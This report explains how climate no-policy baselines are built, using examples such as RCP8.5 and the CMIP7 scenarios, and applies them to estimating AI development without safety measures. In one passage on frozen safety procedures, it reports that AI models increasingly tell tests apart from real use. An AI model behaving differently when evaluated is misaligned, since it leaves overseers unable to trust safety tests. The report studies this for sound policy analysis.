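# Using climate-style baselines to estimate frontier AI growth without safety measures

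## What a climate baseline is

Estimating what AI safety measures achieve requires estimating how capable, widespread and dangerous AI would be if developers and governments had taken no such measures. Climate researchers have worked on the same kind of question for decades. They project how much greenhouse gas people would emit if governments had no climate policy, and compare the result with projections in which governments act. The projection without policy is the best-known kind of climate baseline. Cointe, in *Scenarios*, traces the practice to 1989, when an expert group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research) drew up four scenarios, some with climate policy and some without.

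In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run those systems. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same result from less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

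An open-weight model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A safety measure is any step a developer or government takes to reduce harm from AI. It may be technical, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or legal, such as a law requiring companies to test models before release.

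### Effects as differences between scenarios

A measure's counterfactual is what would have happened without it. The measure's effect is the difference between what happens with it and the counterfactual at the same date. Only one of these outcomes happens, so the other has to be estimated.

Comparing emissions before and after a policy can badly mislead readers about its effect. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly Emissions Gap Report on the distance between countries' climate plans and their goals. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the latest report, puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that counts other gases by their warming effect), within 0.2 billion tonnes of the 2024 figure. That small change could suggest that climate policy achieved nothing, even though average emissions growth slowed from 1.7% a year between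 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. If the older rate had continued from 2016, emissions would have reached roughly 63 billion tonnes in 2025, about 5 billion more than the actual figure.

Extending the old trend gives a crude counterfactual, but it doesn't show how much of those 5 billion tonnes is due to climate policy because it doesn't explain why emissions growth slowed. Economies may have grown less, or solar panels may have become cheaper for reasons that had little to do with governments. To estimate the effect of policy, researchers need a model in which they can remove policy and leave everything else unchanged.

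### From population and prices to emissions

Most such models start from an accounting rule that bears the name of the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya. The Kaya identity splits CO2 emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

The identity is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels out except emissions. It is useful because each factor has its own statistics and forecasts. For example, an invented country might have 10 million people who earn $20,000 each, use 5 megajoules of energy per dollar of income and emit 60 grams of CO2 per megajoule. Multiplying the four figures gives 60 million tonnes a year. The table compares that figure with emissions from three versions of the same country twenty years later.

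| | Today | Later, with a clean-power policy | Later, no policy | Later, no policy but cheaper solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 11 million | 11 million | 11 million |
| Income per person | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Energy per dollar | 5 MJ | 4 MJ | 4 MJ | 4 MJ |
| CO2 per megajoule | 60 g | 50 g | 60 g | 55 g |
| Emissions (million tonnes) | 60 | 66 | 79.2 | 72.6 |

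Suppose the country adopted the policy and recorded emissions of 66 million tonnes twenty years later. Emissions have risen by a tenth, so a before-and-after comparison makes the policy look like a failure. Compared with the first no-policy column, however, the policy cut emissions by 13.2 million tonnes. If solar power would have become cheaper anyway, the right comparison is with the last column, and the cut is 6.6 million tonnes. Both estimates use the same recorded emissions and differ only in what they assume would have happened without the policy, which nobody observed.

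The identity does not describe how its factors affect one another. For example, a carbon tax may lower incomes a little as well as make the power supply cleaner, and cheaper energy may lead people to use more of it. Integrated assessment models (IAMs) add these links. They are computer models that connect the economy to energy, land use and climate. The IAM Consortium, the modellers' own organisation, divides them into two classes in its introduction, *What are IAMs*. Cost-benefit models use a few highly simplified equations to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Process-based models represent power plants, fuels, farming and transport in much more detail, and emission scenarios usually come from these.

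Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) describes how a process-based model runs. Modellers first enter many assumptions, and those about population and economic growth are among the most influential. More people with higher incomes want more heating, transport and manufactured goods, so energy demand rises by an amount that depends on further assumptions about lifestyles and efficiency. The model then meets this demand with the cheapest mix of fuels and technologies. Their costs depend on how technology develops, how much oil and coal is left, and what policies are in force. The model calculates emissions from the fuel mix and land use. Later steps also affect earlier ones. If demand pushes up fuel prices, the higher prices reduce demand, and in some models wind and solar power get cheaper as people install more of them.

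Modellers usually represent climate policy as a price on carbon, which makes coal more expensive relative to wind. They can therefore run the same model twice, with the same population and growth assumptions, once without the carbon price and once with it. The gap between the two runs is the estimated effect of the policy. This is about as close as climate research comes to a controlled experiment on the world economy, although modellers are experimenting on a model, not the economy itself.

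A climate baseline depends on modelling choices that no physical law settles. One is how far ahead the simulated investors look. Some models give them perfect foresight, so an investor will not build a coal plant today if a carbon tax is going to close it in fifteen years. In "myopic" models, which solve each period without regard to later ones, the investor builds the plant. A tax that starts in 2040 can therefore reduce emissions in 2030 only if the model gives investors foresight. Most scenarios also start from an economy with no unemployment and no wasted investment. As Carbon Brief points out, any policy added to such an economy will almost inevitably show up as a cost, so this assumption partly determines the result.

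Process-based models also mostly leave out the economic damage that warming itself would do, and this gap matters most for baselines. *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a widely used no-policy baseline in which the planet warms by 5°C by 2100 and the economy suffers no harm from it. Measuring the cost of climate policy against that baseline makes the policy look too expensive, because it compares the policy with a level of prosperity that could not exist. An AI baseline would have the same defect if it included many serious accidents but no reaction to them from customers, investors or insurers.

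### Four scenarios to compare with

Researchers also have to choose what to compare a policy with. A reference scenario is any scenario used as the central point of comparison, and a no-policy baseline is only one kind. Much of the literature had used the two terms interchangeably before Grant and colleagues separated four kinds of reference scenario and matched each to a purpose.

| Reference scenario | What goes into it | Question it helps to answer |
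|---|---|---|
| No-policy baseline | The effects of climate and energy policy up to a base year, and no climate policy after it | What difference do current policies make? |
| Current-policy | Policies that governments have implemented or planned, extended into the future | How much more effort does a target need than governments are making now? |
| Current-ambition | What governments have pledged, whether or not they have the policies to deliver it | What would a stronger pledge add to the present one? |
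| Central mitigation | A path that meets a set target, with middle-of-the-range assumptions about technology and behaviour | Which route to the target is best, and how far off it are we? |

The 2026 Emissions Gap Report illustrates how far apart these can be. Current policies would lead to warming of 2.8°C this century, and full delivery of countries' latest pledges to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The pledges would therefore reduce warming by 0.2°C compared with current policies. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C with the smallest possible overshoot, which serves as a central mitigation scenario here, peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C. Carbon Brief reports that this path requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, while the pledges would deliver 11–15%.

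The most useful comparison depends on what a government has already decided. The United Kingdom has a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050, so it still has to decide how to get there, and Grant and colleagues see no place for a no-policy baseline in that decision. They would compare the routes with each other and use a current-policy scenario to show scale. If one route needs £20 billion more investment than another, it helps to know that both need £200 billion more than current policies would bring about. A country deciding whether to strengthen its pledge should use its existing pledge as the baseline.

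A no-policy baseline is essential for measuring what existing policies have done. The 2019 Emissions Gap Report used one to show that the climate and energy policies then in force would lower 2030 emissions by only about 4 billion tonnes of CO2. Even for this purpose, Grant and colleagues would give the leading role to a central mitigation scenario, because the remaining work matters more than the progress so far. That advice is hard to follow for AI, which has no agreed counterpart to the 1.5°C limit. Grant and colleagues do recommend a no-policy baseline for measuring the effect of existing policies, and safety measures are the AI equivalent of those policies. Climate modellers, however, are moving away from such baselines. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios for the next round of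 climate modelling. These include a rollback of current policies and an extension of them, but not a no-policy baseline.

The no-policy baseline defined in the table's first row removes climate policy from the base year onward but keeps the effects of earlier policy. With 2025 as the base year, the wind farms that subsidies paid for are still standing, and solar panels still cost what they did in 2025, after decades of public support helped to bring the price down. Comparing against this baseline therefore shows what policy adds after the base year. Estimating what climate policy has achieved since it began requires a much earlier base year and a longer invented history, including the price that solar panels would have reached without the subsidies.

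For AI, this splits the opening question into two. Estimating what would have happened "if developers and governments had taken no safety measures" requires a whole alternative history. A no-policy baseline with 2026 as its base year would instead estimate how AI would develop if nobody took any safety measures from then on. It would still include models already trained to refuse dangerous requests and everything engineers have learned from safety research. This narrower estimate is easier to make because the baseline and the real world share the same history up to 2026, but it does not measure the effect of earlier safety measures.

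### Why "business as usual" is a bad label

Many writers call a no-policy baseline "business as usual". Grant and colleagues want researchers to stop using the phrase for any scenario, mainly because either climate policy or the effects of warming will change the economy substantially. The phrase also suggests that the world is on the no-policy path by default, which is no longer true now that governments have adopted more than 1,200 climate laws and policies, according to a survey they cite.

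Cointe adds that the phrase suggests a single scenario, when many futures are possible without new policy. Climate researchers work with five storylines about how societies might develop, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, none of which includes climate policy. In the storyline of growth fuelled by coal, oil and gas, greenhouse gases and other human influences add about 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. In a storyline of deepening inequality, they add about 6. The specialists who build such scenarios insist that all of them can serve as baselines and that none is more likely than another, but users have tended to pick one. In 1992, for example, the IPCC published six scenarios without climate policy and recommended using the full range, but researchers often took a single high-emission one as their baseline.

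"Business as usual" would be ambiguous for AI as well. Leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, so the phrase could mean either that this testing continues or that it never happened.

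## How climate baselines performed and why the no-policy scenario was dropped

The dispute over "business as usual" centres on RCP8.5, the highest of four emissions paths that climate modellers published in 2011. It replaced an equally high scenario from 2000, and another equally high one replaced it in 2017. Modellers didn't lower the top of the range until 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model, so the differences between the figures below come from emissions, not changes in climate models.

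| Highest scenario | Published | IPCC reports that used it | Warming in 2100, median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2000 | Third and fourth | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | Fifth | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | Sixth | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| CMIP7 High | 2026 | Seventh, in preparation | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

SRES is the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and the number after it is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. SSP5-8.5 combines 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating with SSP5, the fossil-fuelled storyline among the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. CMIP7 is the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same scenarios.

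The 2026 change from SSP5-8.5 to High lowered the scenario's CO2 emissions in 2100 from about 126 billion tonnes a year, roughly three times the present rate, to 55 billion. It also halved total emissions from 2024 to 2100, from about 7,600 billion tonnes to about 3,820 billion.

Real emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. They then flattened and have stayed closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) in *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario*. A no-policy baseline should diverge from real emissions once governments adopt policies, so the divergence alone doesn't show that RCP8.5 was a bad baseline. Judging it requires knowing how much of the divergence policy caused, which can't be determined from emissions records.

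### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

The modellers who assembled the RCPs wanted four paths far enough apart for climate models to give distinguishable results. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how the modellers reviewed 324 published scenarios, found 37 that met their criteria, and settled on four levels of heating. They chose an even number so that users would have no obvious middle scenario to adopt.

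Many users adopted RCP8.5, the highest of the four scenarios, partly because it was the only one labelled a "baseline". RCP2.6 was a mitigation scenario, and RCP4.5 and RCP6 were stabilisation scenarios, so researchers comparing worlds with and without climate policy would naturally choose RCP8.5 for the latter. But RCP8.5 lay near the 90th percentile of the baselines then in the literature, and many others were close to RCP6. Modellers thought that level about as likely as RCP8.5 in a world without climate policy, according to Hausfather in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*.

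Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) added to the confusion in *RCP 8.5* by calling the scenario "a relatively conservative business as usual case", a phrase that Kummer (2015) singled out as inaccurate. They had built the scenario from high population growth, slow income growth and modest technical progress. Riahi was later first author of the 2022 IPCC chapter that Hausfather cites for the view that RCP8.5 is not a typical business-as-usual projection and is useful only as a high-risk case.

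Others continued to defend the label "business as usual". In a 2021 statement quoted in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026), Chris Field, who had co-chaired an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, called it an accurate description of a fossil-fuelled path with no climate policies. They had a point if the phrase means only "no climate policy", but most readers take it to mean "what would probably have happened without climate policy", and in that sense the label is wrong. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2011 overview, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk scenario.

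It is harder to say whether RCP 8.5 was plausible even as an extreme. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, argues that it never was, because it needs world coal use to grow about sevenfold between 2015 and 2100. Coal use grew by less than 10% in the first ten of those years, whereas sevenfold growth at a constant percentage rate would have meant about 26%. But a shortfall of that size over one decade does not rule out an 85-year path. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi raised a stronger objection in 2017, when they doubted that the world had enough recoverable coal.

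RCP8.5 looked more plausible in 2011, when global emissions had risen 30% in a decade and coal use nearly 50%. In 2008, Pielke himself and two co-authors had criticised baseline scenarios for assuming that too much decarbonisation would happen without climate policy. Hausfather thinks it is hard to rule out that coal could have dominated the century. The fairer reading seems to be that RCP8.5 was already a stretch when modellers published it and has become much less plausible since.

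Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy used cumulative emissions to defend RCP8.5 in 2020, in a piece that TABLE reproduces in part. They found that cumulative emissions agreed with RCP8.5 to within 1%, and judged it the best match out to mid-century under current and stated policies. Cumulative totals are a lenient test, however, because two paths that share most of their history will have similar totals for years after their annual emissions diverge.

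The mislabelling had political consequences. In May 2025 a White House order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. A year later President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, although the IPCC does not make or own the scenarios. Zeke Hausfather nonetheless told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the complaint about the "business as usual" label was reasonable.

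### How much of the gap was progress?

The choice of baseline matters most when someone uses it to estimate how much action has achieved. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, King (2026) credits climate action with the removal of the old top scenario, SSP5-8.5. Action did contribute, but the estimated size of its contribution depends on the baseline. SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.6°C of warming in 2100, while CMIP7's Medium scenario, which extends the policies in force in 2025, leads to 2.9°C. Anyone who treats SSP5-8.5 as the no-action baseline will conclude that climate action has prevented 1.7°C of warming.

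Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that to real progress. The rest is there because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely baseline. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) calculates the 0.7°C by subtracting 2.8°C, the preliminary figure for the Medium scenario, from about 3.5°C, the average warming by 2100 in the baseline scenarios from the database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment.

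- Whole gap, from the highest baseline: 4.6 − 2.9 = 1.7°C
- Estimated progress, from the average baseline: 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C
- Overstatement from crediting the whole gap: 1.7 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.4 times

The 0.7°C estimate is uncertain. The same subtraction gives 0.6°C with the final figure of 2.9°C for Medium. The database dates from 2022, so some of its baselines already include part of the fall in clean-energy costs since 2011, which makes the estimate of progress slightly too low. Hausfather's other review puts the median baseline at the time of the RCPs at about 4°C, which would raise the estimate to 1.1°C. Climate Action Tracker, which follows governments' policies, lowered its own projection by 1°C, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. Reasonable choices of baseline therefore give estimates from 0.6°C to 1.1°C, all well below 1.7°C.

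Hausfather and colleagues describe the 0.7°C as the combined effect of policy and technology. They decline to isolate the effect of the Paris Agreement, because clean energy would probably have become cheaper without it. An AI researcher would make two mistakes by subtracting the harm AI does today from the most alarming forecast of a few years ago and crediting safety measures with the difference. The forecast would be a poor baseline, and even with a sensible one, some of the difference could have other causes.

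### Why the 2026 scenarios start from current policies

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the CMIP7 scenarios in April 2026, and the emissions data followed on 1 September. They required every scenario to be plausible given the current state of the world. They say SSP5-8.5 no longer meets this requirement because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions trends. A scenario with no climate policy also fails, since governments would first have to undo their existing policies.

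The designers also had a practical reason to drop the no-policy scenario. Climate models take so much computing time that modelling groups can run only a few scenarios, and each has to be useful to researchers who study floods, harvests or ice sheets as well as to those who study policy. The designers therefore put current policies in the middle of the range and asked what would happen if governments kept, strengthened or weakened them.

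Medium includes only policies that governments are officially implementing as of 2025, and it leaves out pledges and net-zero targets with no policy behind them. It assumes that the included policies stay in place and that no new ones follow. Van Vuuren and colleagues say this gives later studies a clearer baseline for measuring new long-term policies, and they warn against treating Medium as the most likely future. High is a rollback scenario in which governments weaken or abandon existing climate policy, cooperation breaks down, and interest in fossil fuels revives. Its designers state that it is neither "business as usual" nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

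The scenario designers gave none of the seven scenarios a probability, arguing that this requires subjective judgments that researchers do not widely share. The RCPs also had no probabilities, and readers supplied their own. The new scenarios' plainer names and explicit warnings may keep readers from doing so again, but a careless user could still call the High scenario the default.

### What High minus Medium measures

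The set has no no-policy scenario to compare with current policies. Subtracting Medium from High gives 3.3 − 2.9 = 0.4°C, but this doesn't isolate the effect of keeping today's policies instead of repealing them, because the two scenarios also differ in other ways.

| | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | Rolled back | Kept at 2025 level |
| Storyline | SSP3, regional rivalry | SSP2, middle of the road |
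| Model | GCAM | IMAGE |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

The storylines describe very different economies. In their original versions, SSP3 had 12.6 billion people in 2100 with an average income of $21,000, while SSP2 had 9 billion people with $59,000. SSP3's economy was about half the size, which lowers emissions, but its technology was far dirtier, which raises them, so the net effect on the 0.4°C could go either way. Modellers have since revised both storylines, but the contrast remains.

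The designers chose SSP3 for High because people in that world would find it harder to adapt to warming, which makes it more useful for studying damage. They did not have policy comparisons in mind. Modelling teams had tried versions of High based on SSP3 and on SSP5, the fossil-fuelled growth storyline, and found fairly similar emissions. High also includes slower progress in clean energy, which could come from repealed policy or from a shortage of materials for wind turbines and batteries.

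The warming ranges for the two scenarios overlap heavily (2.6–4.4°C and 2.2–3.9°C), but the uncertainty in the climate's response is less of a problem than this makes it look. Hausfather ran both scenarios through the same 841 versions of the climate model, and a version that warms a lot under one scenario also warms a lot under the other. Subtracting one result from the other therefore removes much of that uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the effects of the differences in storyline and energy model.

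The earlier RCPs had the same problem. In 2011, van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledged that they had taken the RCPs from different teams to get a wider variety of results, so the scenarios differed in more than their level of heating. A clean estimate would run one model with one storyline twice, once with current policies and once with a rollback. The CMIP7 designers asked teams for several versions of each scenario, so their database may allow such comparisons, but the seven headline scenarios do not.

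### Three faults and the direction of their errors

Grant and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the baselines climate researchers have used. Each biases estimates in a predictable direction.

Modellers have repeatedly underestimated how fast clean technology would get cheaper, especially solar panels and electric cars. A baseline with outdated solar costs projects too much coal use, so a policy measured against it is credited with progress that would have happened anyway. Correcting this is difficult because policy caused some of the progress. Hausfather and colleagues trace solar power's development through research at Bell Labs in the 1950s and the US Department of Energy in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan in the 1990s and 2000s, and then enormous Chinese investment. A modeller who uses today's solar prices in a scenario without climate policy includes the effects of those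 subsidies in the baseline, and so understates what policy has done.

In the invented country of the previous section, the policy cut emissions by 13.2 million tonnes if solar power would otherwise have stayed expensive, and by 6.6 million if it would have become cheap anyway. Suppose that earlier subsidies caused half the improvement in solar power and the market caused the other half. To measure the effect of all climate policy together, the modeller should then include only the market's half in the baseline. That makes baseline emissions 57.5 grams per megajoule, instead of 55 or 60. Total baseline emissions are then 75.9 million tonnes, and the cut is 9.9 million. But a modeller can't read these shares off a price chart, and for one country they also depend on subsidies elsewhere, since German support for solar made panels cheaper for everyone.

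Besides inflating the estimated cost of climate policy, leaving climate damage out of the baseline tends to overstate emissions, since a world made poorer by warming would produce and burn less. The CMIP7 designers left it out deliberately because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Existing models can also represent only part of the damage, so including it would make the results incomplete and somewhat arbitrary. The designers accept that their scenarios are therefore plausible only if warming is assumed to do no harm, and that this assumption is hardest to defend for the High scenario. The omission is appropriate for scenarios used as inputs to climate models, but it would be a serious defect in a cost-benefit comparison.

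The last weakness is that baselines go out of date. If governments already have climate policies, a no-policy baseline describes a world that no longer exists, and measuring a new policy against it attributes the achievements and costs of older policies to the new one. Grant and colleagues worry most about the costs, because an inflated estimate can discourage governments from acting. Slow production makes the problem worse. The scenarios for CMIP6, the previous phase, used historical data up to 2015, and by the time climate model results were available around 2020, several "future" years were already past. With the same five-year lag, an AI baseline released today would rely on data from before ChatGPT. For CMIP7, modellers matched emissions to observations for 2023, stayed close to current trends through 2025, and let the scenarios diverge only from 2026.

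### Would simple trends do better?

The economist Ivo Welch thinks researchers should replace the storylines altogether. Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, starts from a shorter relative of the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × income per person × emissions per unit of income

He takes population from UN forecasts and extrapolates the two ratios from data for 1981 to 2021. His model for each ratio R is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm changes every year by a constant average amount μ plus a random shock:

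log R(t) = log R(t−1) + μ + shock

After T years the expected change is T × μ, while the uncertainty grows only with the square root of T. Welch also applies the model directly to emissions per person, which have been almost flat for decades. It gives 6.4 tonnes of CO2 per person in 2100, with a 95% range of 4.2 to 9.6, compared with about 5.3 tonnes in 2021.

He compares five SSP scenarios with these trends and finds all of them implausible. The average income of $140,000 in SSP5 is at the 99.998th percentile of his forecast. The $38,000 in SSP4, the inequality storyline, has a probability of about one in 180,000, and SSP3 is even less likely. Total emissions in SSP4 look reasonable only because its implausibly low income offsets its implausibly dirty technology. His central estimate without further intervention is 4,200 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2021 to 2100, with a range of 2,900 to 6,300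 billion. SSP5-8.5, at about 7,800 billion, is above that range.

Welch's criticism of SSP3, SSP4 and SSP5 has merit, but he misjudges SSP1-2.6 and SSP2-4.5 by testing them as if they were no-policy baselines. Modellers reach those low levels of heating by adding climate policy to the storylines, so the rapid technical progress he finds hard to believe is largely an effect of that policy.

Welch's replacement has a related flaw, because it extends an emissions trend from 1981 to 2021 that solar subsidies, fuel-efficiency rules and carbon prices all helped to shape. It therefore assumes that policy will keep delivering improvements at its past rate, which makes it closer to a loose current-policy scenario than to a world without policy. Like the SSP modellers, Welch also leaves out the effect of climate damage on growth. He concedes that his probabilities are probably overconfident, because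 the underlying processes are unlikely to stay stable for 80 years.

A comparison with CMIP7 shows how much the choice of method matters. Once the periods are aligned, the Medium scenario's 2,814 billion tonnes is almost exactly at the bottom of Welch's range, which he reaches only by setting population, income and technology all to their 1-in-100 low-emission values. Even the High scenario is below his central estimate. But a similar statistical model by Liu and Raftery, which Welch cites as broadly in agreement with his own, has a median of 3,200 billion tonnes and a 95% range of 1,870 to 5,500 billion, so Medium is quite ordinary under that model. Extrapolation makes the assumptions easier to see and update, but forecasters still have to decide which trends will last.

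### What no-policy baselines are still good for

A no-policy baseline helps measure what existing policies have achieved, and it is also useful when nobody can be sure that those policies will last. In that case, Grant and colleagues suggest showing it next to a current-policy scenario so that readers see a range. American climate policy, which the Trump administration is now rolling back, is an obvious candidate for this approach.

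A rollback scenario such as High can't fully replace a no-policy baseline. Hausfather points out that repealing today's climate policies would not bring back the coal use of RCP8.5, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are now cheap and would stay in use. A comparison with High therefore measures only the effects that depend on keeping the policies, and omits those that earlier policies have already made permanent. If a subsidy worked so well that it is no longer needed, repealing it would change nothing, so the comparison would show no effect from it. A no-policy baseline with an early enough base year would count that effect.

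## Deciding which safety measures the AI baseline leaves out

Climate modellers can remove most climate policy from a model by setting the carbon price to zero. AI safety measures have no equivalent setting. Developers take some measures and governments take others, and several also make AI more useful or serve a military purpose. Anyone building an AI baseline therefore has to decide measure by measure which to remove.

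### The measures and where they stand

Some safety measures limit capability, meaning what an AI system can do. Others slow diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users. The rest try to reduce the harm a system does at a given level of capability and diffusion.

| Measure | Who acts | Since | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | Developers | 2022 on a large scale | Harm |
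| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Developers | About 2022 | Harm |
| Staged or withheld release | Developers | 2019, with OpenAI's GPT-2 | Diffusion |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Developers | No clear start; in company safety frameworks since 2023 | Diffusion |
| Disclosure laws | EU and US states | 2025 in the EU, 2026 in California | Harm |
| Government access before release | UK and US institutes, by agreement with developers | 2024 | Harm |
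| Limits on exports of chips and models | US government | 2022 for chips | Capability in China, and diffusion |

Of the measures in the table, only the export limits directly cap capability. California's laws, for example, set no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A world without these measures should therefore differ from the real one mainly in how widely AI spreads and how much harm it does, unless safety work has large side effects on the pace of research.

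Developers' safety commitments are still mostly voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

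The US states of California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of this practice into law. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares their rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only California's are in force. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with the first requirement for yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law also takes effect in January 2027, but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (DWT, 2026) gives January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties.

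Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

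Disclosure laws are hard to represent in a baseline because they work mostly through later decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government checks their claims, partly to gather evidence for future policy. A model that removes the disclosure law and also rules out future policy will therefore leave out much of the law's intended effect. The law's estimated effect will be close to zero even if the evidence would have led to a good law two years later.

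### Four possible baselines

A team could remove these measures in at least four ways.

| Baseline | What happens in it | Question it helps to answer | How plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work ever | Nobody has ever taken a safety measure | What have safety measures achieved in total? | Hardly at all, and perhaps not coherent |
| No new measures after a stated date | Past work keeps its effects, but nobody takes any safety measure from then on | What will continuing today's measures achieve? | Unlikely, but possible to describe |
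| Current measures frozen | Today's laws and practices continue and apply to new models, without getting stronger or weaker | What would a further measure add? | Reasonable for a year or two |
| Rollback | Governments or developers weaken or drop existing measures | What would weakening them cost? | Likely in part, unlikely across the board |

"No new measures" is the AI version of a climate no-policy baseline, and "current measures frozen" corresponds to a current-policy scenario. They differ in whether developers keep applying existing measures to new models. Suppose a company tests its 2027 model for dangerous abilities. Under "no new measures", that test is a new measure and the baseline leaves it out, even if the company ran the same test on earlier models. Under "current measures frozen", the company runs the test as usual.

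In climate models these two kinds of baseline diverge slowly, because a subsidised wind farm runs for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and each new model needs its own safety training and tests. If all safety work stopped today, most of the protection in current models would disappear as companies retired those models, perhaps within a year or two. But engineers would still know how to train a model to refuse harmful requests, so a company could restore the protection quickly.

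"Frozen" also needs a definition. A team could freeze the procedure, so that developers run the tests of 2026 on a 2028 model. Those tests would probably become less informative, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A team could instead freeze safety's share of compute, so that safety work grows as fast as compute. Or it could freeze the level of protection, but keeping a much stronger model equally safe may take far more work. Freezing the procedure is closest to what climate modellers do with adopted policies, and it seems the best default. Even then, safeguards would change, because some companies promise in their frameworks to strengthen them once a model reaches a given level of capability. A frozen scenario should assume that companies keep those promises.

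Laws that have been passed but do not yet apply raise a further problem. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed many of these duties to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A frozen baseline drawn up in June with the original date would have been wrong by August. The sensible convention is to include these laws from their official start dates and run a second version without them, which would show how much the result depends on laws not yet in force.

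A rollback scenario has to treat measures separately rather than weaken "EU regulation" as a whole, because one law can relax some rules while keeping or adding others. According to National Law Review, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and added two bans from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems for making realistic intimate imagery, and the other covers systems for making child sexual abuse material.

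In the United States there is better evidence for a partial rollback. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York lawmakers weakened the state's RAISE Act before it took effect. They cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). They also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). But Illinois adopted a similar requirement in the same year, so a rollback everywhere at once looks unlikely.

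### Could anyone have sold AI without safety work?

A baseline that leaves out all safety work, though it seems a natural choice for measuring what safety measures have achieved, may describe a world with no usable chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If asked a question at this stage, it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Developers fix this with further training, including training on human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

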